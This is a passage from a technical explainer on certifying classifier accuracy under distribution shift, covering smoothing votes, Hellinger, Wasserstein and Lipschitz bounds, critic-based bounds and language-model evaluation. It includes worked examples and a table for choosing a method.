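The vote has the better guarantee when each picture can move only a short distance. When only the average distance is limited, an attacker can use the whole allowance on the pictures with the smallest radii, turning each from right to wrong. The randomised model loses accuracy more gradually. Its figures are also somewhat low, because the calculation counts its accuracy as zero on pictures that the vote got wrong.

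Certifying inputs one at a time takes far more computation than certifying average accuracy. At about 15 seconds per picture, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures would take a billion runs of the model and about 42 hours, compared with 25 seconds for average accuracy.

The vote also requires running the model many times for each prediction after deployment. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker could force more abstentions by altering a picture until the leading answer has a probability just above one half, where a modest number of copies isn't enough to determine the winner.

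As mentioned earlier, Cohen and colleagues correct the observed share A of certified pictures for the few certificates that may be false. For m pictures, each certified with error probability α, the true share is at least

(A − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/δ) / m) − ln(1/δ) / (3m)) / (1 − α)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 500 ImageNet pictures, A = 0.49 and α = δ = 0.001, this gives 0.48. The correction allows for the random noise but not for the choice of pictures, so the result describes those 500 pictures. A claim about the source of the pictures would need a sampling margin of about seven points.

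Cohen and colleagues also consider image size, which matters for both kinds of certificate when distance is measured in pixels. If an image has twice the width and height, the model can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. The tester can therefore double σ without losing accuracy, and every certified radius doubles. Because the penalty ψ(ε) depends only on ε/σ, a Wasserstein certificate can cover twice the shift with the same penalty.

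### A changed mix of inputs, with no added noise

The Hellinger distance measures how much two distributions overlap. If they give probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ to outcome i, its square is

H² = 1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The Hellinger distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. In 2022, Maurice Weber and colleagues used it to bound the performance of any black-box function under a shift in the data, so the tester doesn't need to know the function's inner workings.

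For accuracy, the bound has a simple form. Suppose the model has accuracy a on D and b on D̃, and the Hellinger distance between D and D̃ is at most ρ. Sorting the examples into right and wrong answers can't increase the distance, so

√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) ≥ 1 − ρ²

The smallest b that satisfies this is

b = cos²(arccos √a + arccos(1 − ρ²))

or 0 if the two angles add up to more than 90°. Since b rises with a, the tester can insert a lower confidence bound for a, and the result holds with the same confidence. If a base model run without noise has a lower confidence bound of 0.872, a shift of ρ = 0.1 leaves an accuracy of at least 0.764.

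Like total variation, the Hellinger distance is 1 if the new archive shares no picture with the old one, so this bound gives no useful guarantee when every picture is recoloured slightly.

The exception is an archive whose colours already vary a lot. Suppose every scene in D appears under natural tints that follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.8, and a new camera shifts them all by 0.2. The old and new archives overlap heavily, with a Hellinger distance of about 0.088, and the formula gives an accuracy of at least 0.778 without added noise. But the tester has to assume the natural tints follow this distribution, whereas smoothing noise creates the overlap by design.

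The Hellinger distance is the better choice when the proportions of different subpopulations change but the data within each stays the same. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the data into subpopulations and shows how the total distance depends on changes in their shares and changes within them. If only the shares change, finding the worst case becomes a small convex optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently.

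In an earlier example, a model was right on 95% of dogs and 80% of cats, and cats rose from 10% to 30% of the pictures. This shift has a Hellinger distance of 0.18. The next table compares the guarantees that different methods give for the new accuracy, ignoring sampling error.

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Subtract the total variation of 0.20 | 0.735 |
| Hellinger bound from the overall accuracy of 0.935 | 0.757 |
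| Hellinger bound from each class's accuracy, with only the shares changing | 0.905 |

The last figure is the model's actual accuracy at 30% cats. The tester can use the certificate without knowing the new proportions, because it covers every mix from 0.4% to 30% cats.

Kang and colleagues developed the method to certify fairness. They look for the worst expected loss (a measure of prediction error) over "fair" distributions within distance ρ, in which every group has the same proportion of each label. In lending data, the same share of applicants would repay in every group. If no fair distribution lies within ρ, there is nothing to certify. For example, if two groups of equal size repay 80% and 60% of their loans, the nearest fair distribution is about 0.078 away, so ρ must be at least that large.

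Kang and colleagues report tight certificates on six real data sets when only the proportions of groups and labels change. Their more general version also allows the people within each group to change. It still gave useful limits, but its optimisation is harder because the worst case can differ within every subpopulation.

### Small movements, with no added noise

A tester can also keep the Wasserstein distance without adding noise, but the guarantee then depends on how sensitive the network is. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the network's loss, which is the largest change in loss per unit of movement in the input. If the inputs move by at most ε on average, then by the coupling argument the expected loss rises by at most Lε.

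These methods usually bound the cross-entropy loss instead of accuracy. This loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives the correct label. When the network is wrong, q is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. The error rate is therefore at most the expected loss divided by ln 2. An upper bound of 0.2 on the expected loss certifies an accuracy of at least 0.71, although the real accuracy may be much higher.

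The simplest way to bound L is to multiply together the most that each layer can stretch a difference between its inputs. If each of 20 layers can double a difference, the bound is about a million, even though the network may be far less sensitive than that on every real input.

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) use the structure of the network to get a smaller L in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, so the network is linear within each of many regions. They take L from the steepest region. They also construct damaging distributions that give a lower limit on the worst-case loss, and prove a condition under which this limit equals the certificate's upper limit. Under that condition, no smaller penalty would be valid for that network.

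The paper's example of matching limits uses a network with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units. A practical network has far too many regions to check them all, so Le and colleagues suggest a lower limit that uses only the regions around the sample points. Their upper bound for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can grow like n^(H/2), where n is the input size and H is the number of layers. With n = 100 and H = 12, this factor is 10¹².

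Le and colleagues claim tighter certificates than existing methods, which they criticise for using global Lipschitz constants or expensive duality calculations. But their main comparison on standard image collections measures the strength of attacks, not the size of certificates, so it doesn't support this claim. It does show how much damage attacks can do when only the average change is limited. One network trained to resist attacks classified 93.68% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 73.71% when a standard set of attacks could change each value in every picture by up to 8/255, and to 32.90% when the largest change in each picture only had to average at most 8/255 across pictures.

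Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid a single L for the whole network by searching around each picture. For a picture z₀, they find the alteration z that maximises

loss(z) − γ × distance(z, z₀)²

where γ is a charge for movement. If the average squared movement is at most r², the expected loss is at most γr² plus the average of these maxima, plus a term for sampling error. For example, suppose the loss rises by 0.5 per unit of distance everywhere. With r = 0.2 and the best γ, 1.25, the expected loss rises by at most 0.1.

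The search is reliable only if the loss is smooth enough for γ to give it a single peak. ReLU networks are not smooth, and finding their worst alteration is in general NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every case. Sinha and colleagues therefore use smooth units. Their training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the trained network classified at least 99% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training pictures.

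Sinha and colleagues warn that their bounds may be too large for security-critical use because the sampling term grows with the network's complexity. Their plots of the certificate leave this term out. The term is large because the theorem covers every possible setting of the network at once, including one trained on the same data. A tester with a finished network, a fixed γ and fresh pictures could instead apply Hoeffding's inequality to the maxima, if the loss has a known upper limit.

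The limit on squared movement is also stricter than ε. With an average movement of 0.2, the average squared movement is 0.04 if every picture moves equally but 4 if only 1% of them move.

Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, offer a much faster estimate. Let V be the average loss on all pictures, W the average loss on misclassified pictures, and G the root-mean-square slope of the loss. For a root-mean-square movement of δ, the share of its accuracy that the network keeps is at least approximately

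(W − V − δG) / (W − V)

If W = 2, V = 0.4, G = 5 and δ = 0.02, this is about 94%, so an accuracy of 0.90 would fall no lower than about 0.84. This is because the shift can raise the total loss by at most δG, and each newly misclassified picture accounts for part of that increase.

For attacks that limit the movement of every picture, computing the bounds took between 0.17 and 1.46 seconds per batch of 100 pictures, compared with 175 to 2,369 seconds for a standard set of attacks. But the formula is exact only as δ shrinks to zero, and it assumes that a small shift rarely changes whether a picture is classified correctly. At δ = 8/255, the supposed lower bound exceeded the measured accuracy for some networks. The formula is useful for comparing many networks quickly, but it doesn't certify accuracy under a shift of a stated size.

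### Unlabelled data from the new source

Sometimes the new pictures are already available but unlabelled. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) use such pictures to bound the model's error without choosing a distance or an ε.

They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on the original pictures and disagree with it on the new ones. If the critic's answers were the true labels, the model would do well on the old pictures and badly on the new ones. The bound assumes that the real labels are no worse for the model than this. Let Δ be the rate of disagreement on the new pictures minus the rate on the original ones. With n labelled original pictures and m unlabelled new ones, kept separate from the critic's training, the error on the new distribution is at most

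original error + Δ + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where the original error and Δ are the values measured on the samples. In an invented example, a model is wrong on 12.5% of the original pictures, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of those and 15% of the new ones. With 10,000 pictures from each source and δ = 0.001, the error is at most 0.125 + 0.13 + 0.042 = 0.297, so the accuracy is at least 0.703.

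The bound is only "almost" provable because it depends on an assumption about the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the critic to linear functions of the network's learned features, so the true labels could in principle be more damaging than any such critic. They argue that this is unlikely because nobody chooses the true labels to make the model fail. In their experiments, the bound held in effectively every case, including shifts that lowered accuracy by as much as 70%. Later checks with labels confirmed the assumption with high probability for more than half the data sets.

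They also note that the bound is likely to fail when a training method deliberately makes the old and new pictures look alike to the network. This stops the critic from finding disagreements, even if the model is making many mistakes. The bound did fail for some networks trained this way, though it overestimated accuracy by less than earlier methods did.

If the tester can label some of the new pictures, an ordinary lower confidence bound is simpler. With 1,000 independently drawn and labelled pictures, its margin is about 3.5 points at an accuracy of 0.875 and 99.9% confidence. It needs no assumption about a critic or the size of the shift, but it applies only to the distribution that produced those pictures.

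### Language models

The same bounds apply to a language model if the tester can score its answers. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts independently from a stated distribution, gets one answer to each, and judges 9,900 of them acceptable. The binomial bound then gives 99.9% confidence that the model's answers are acceptable at least 98.6% of the time on that distribution. One answer per prompt is enough even if the answers are partly random, for the same reason that one tint per picture is.

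This bound does not allow for a change in the prompts, but the Hellinger formula can add that allowance without access to the model's internals. A Hellinger distance of ρ = 0.1 is enough for one kind of prompt to grow from 10% to 20% of the total. The guaranteed share of acceptable answers then falls from about 98.6% to about 93.5%. Prompts of a kind that never occurred in the original distribution need a separate allowance.

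A tester could also apply the smoothing procedure to small edits. Let the distance between two prompts of equal length be the number of words that differ, and let the noise hide each word independently with probability h. Two prompts that differ in d words give identical noisy copies whenever the noise hides all d of them, so the penalty is

ψ(ε) = 1 − h^ε

This curve is concave, as the theorem requires. But even if the noise hides 80% of the words, an average change of one word lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 20 percentage points. With so little of the prompt left, this version is practical only for the few tasks that can usually be done from a handful of words.

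### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | What it assumes | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many inputs change slightly, and average accuracy matters | Wasserstein certificate for the randomised model | Average movement of at most ε | Noise in use, and a penalty of ψ(ε) |
| One particular answer must stay the same | Vote over noisy copies | That input moves by less than R | About 100,000 runs to certify each input |
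| The mix of classes or groups changes | Hellinger bound | The old and new distributions overlap | Useless for a small change to every input |
| Inputs change slightly, and noise is unacceptable | Lipschitz or duality bound | A limit on how fast the loss changes | Usually bounds the loss, and often loosely |
| Many networks need a quick comparison | First-order estimate | A very small shift | No guarantee at a fixed shift size |
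| Unlabelled new data are available | Trained critic | The true labels are no worse than the critic's | The assumption may fail |
| Labelled new data are available | Ordinary lower confidence bound | Independent draws from the new distribution | Covers only that distribution |
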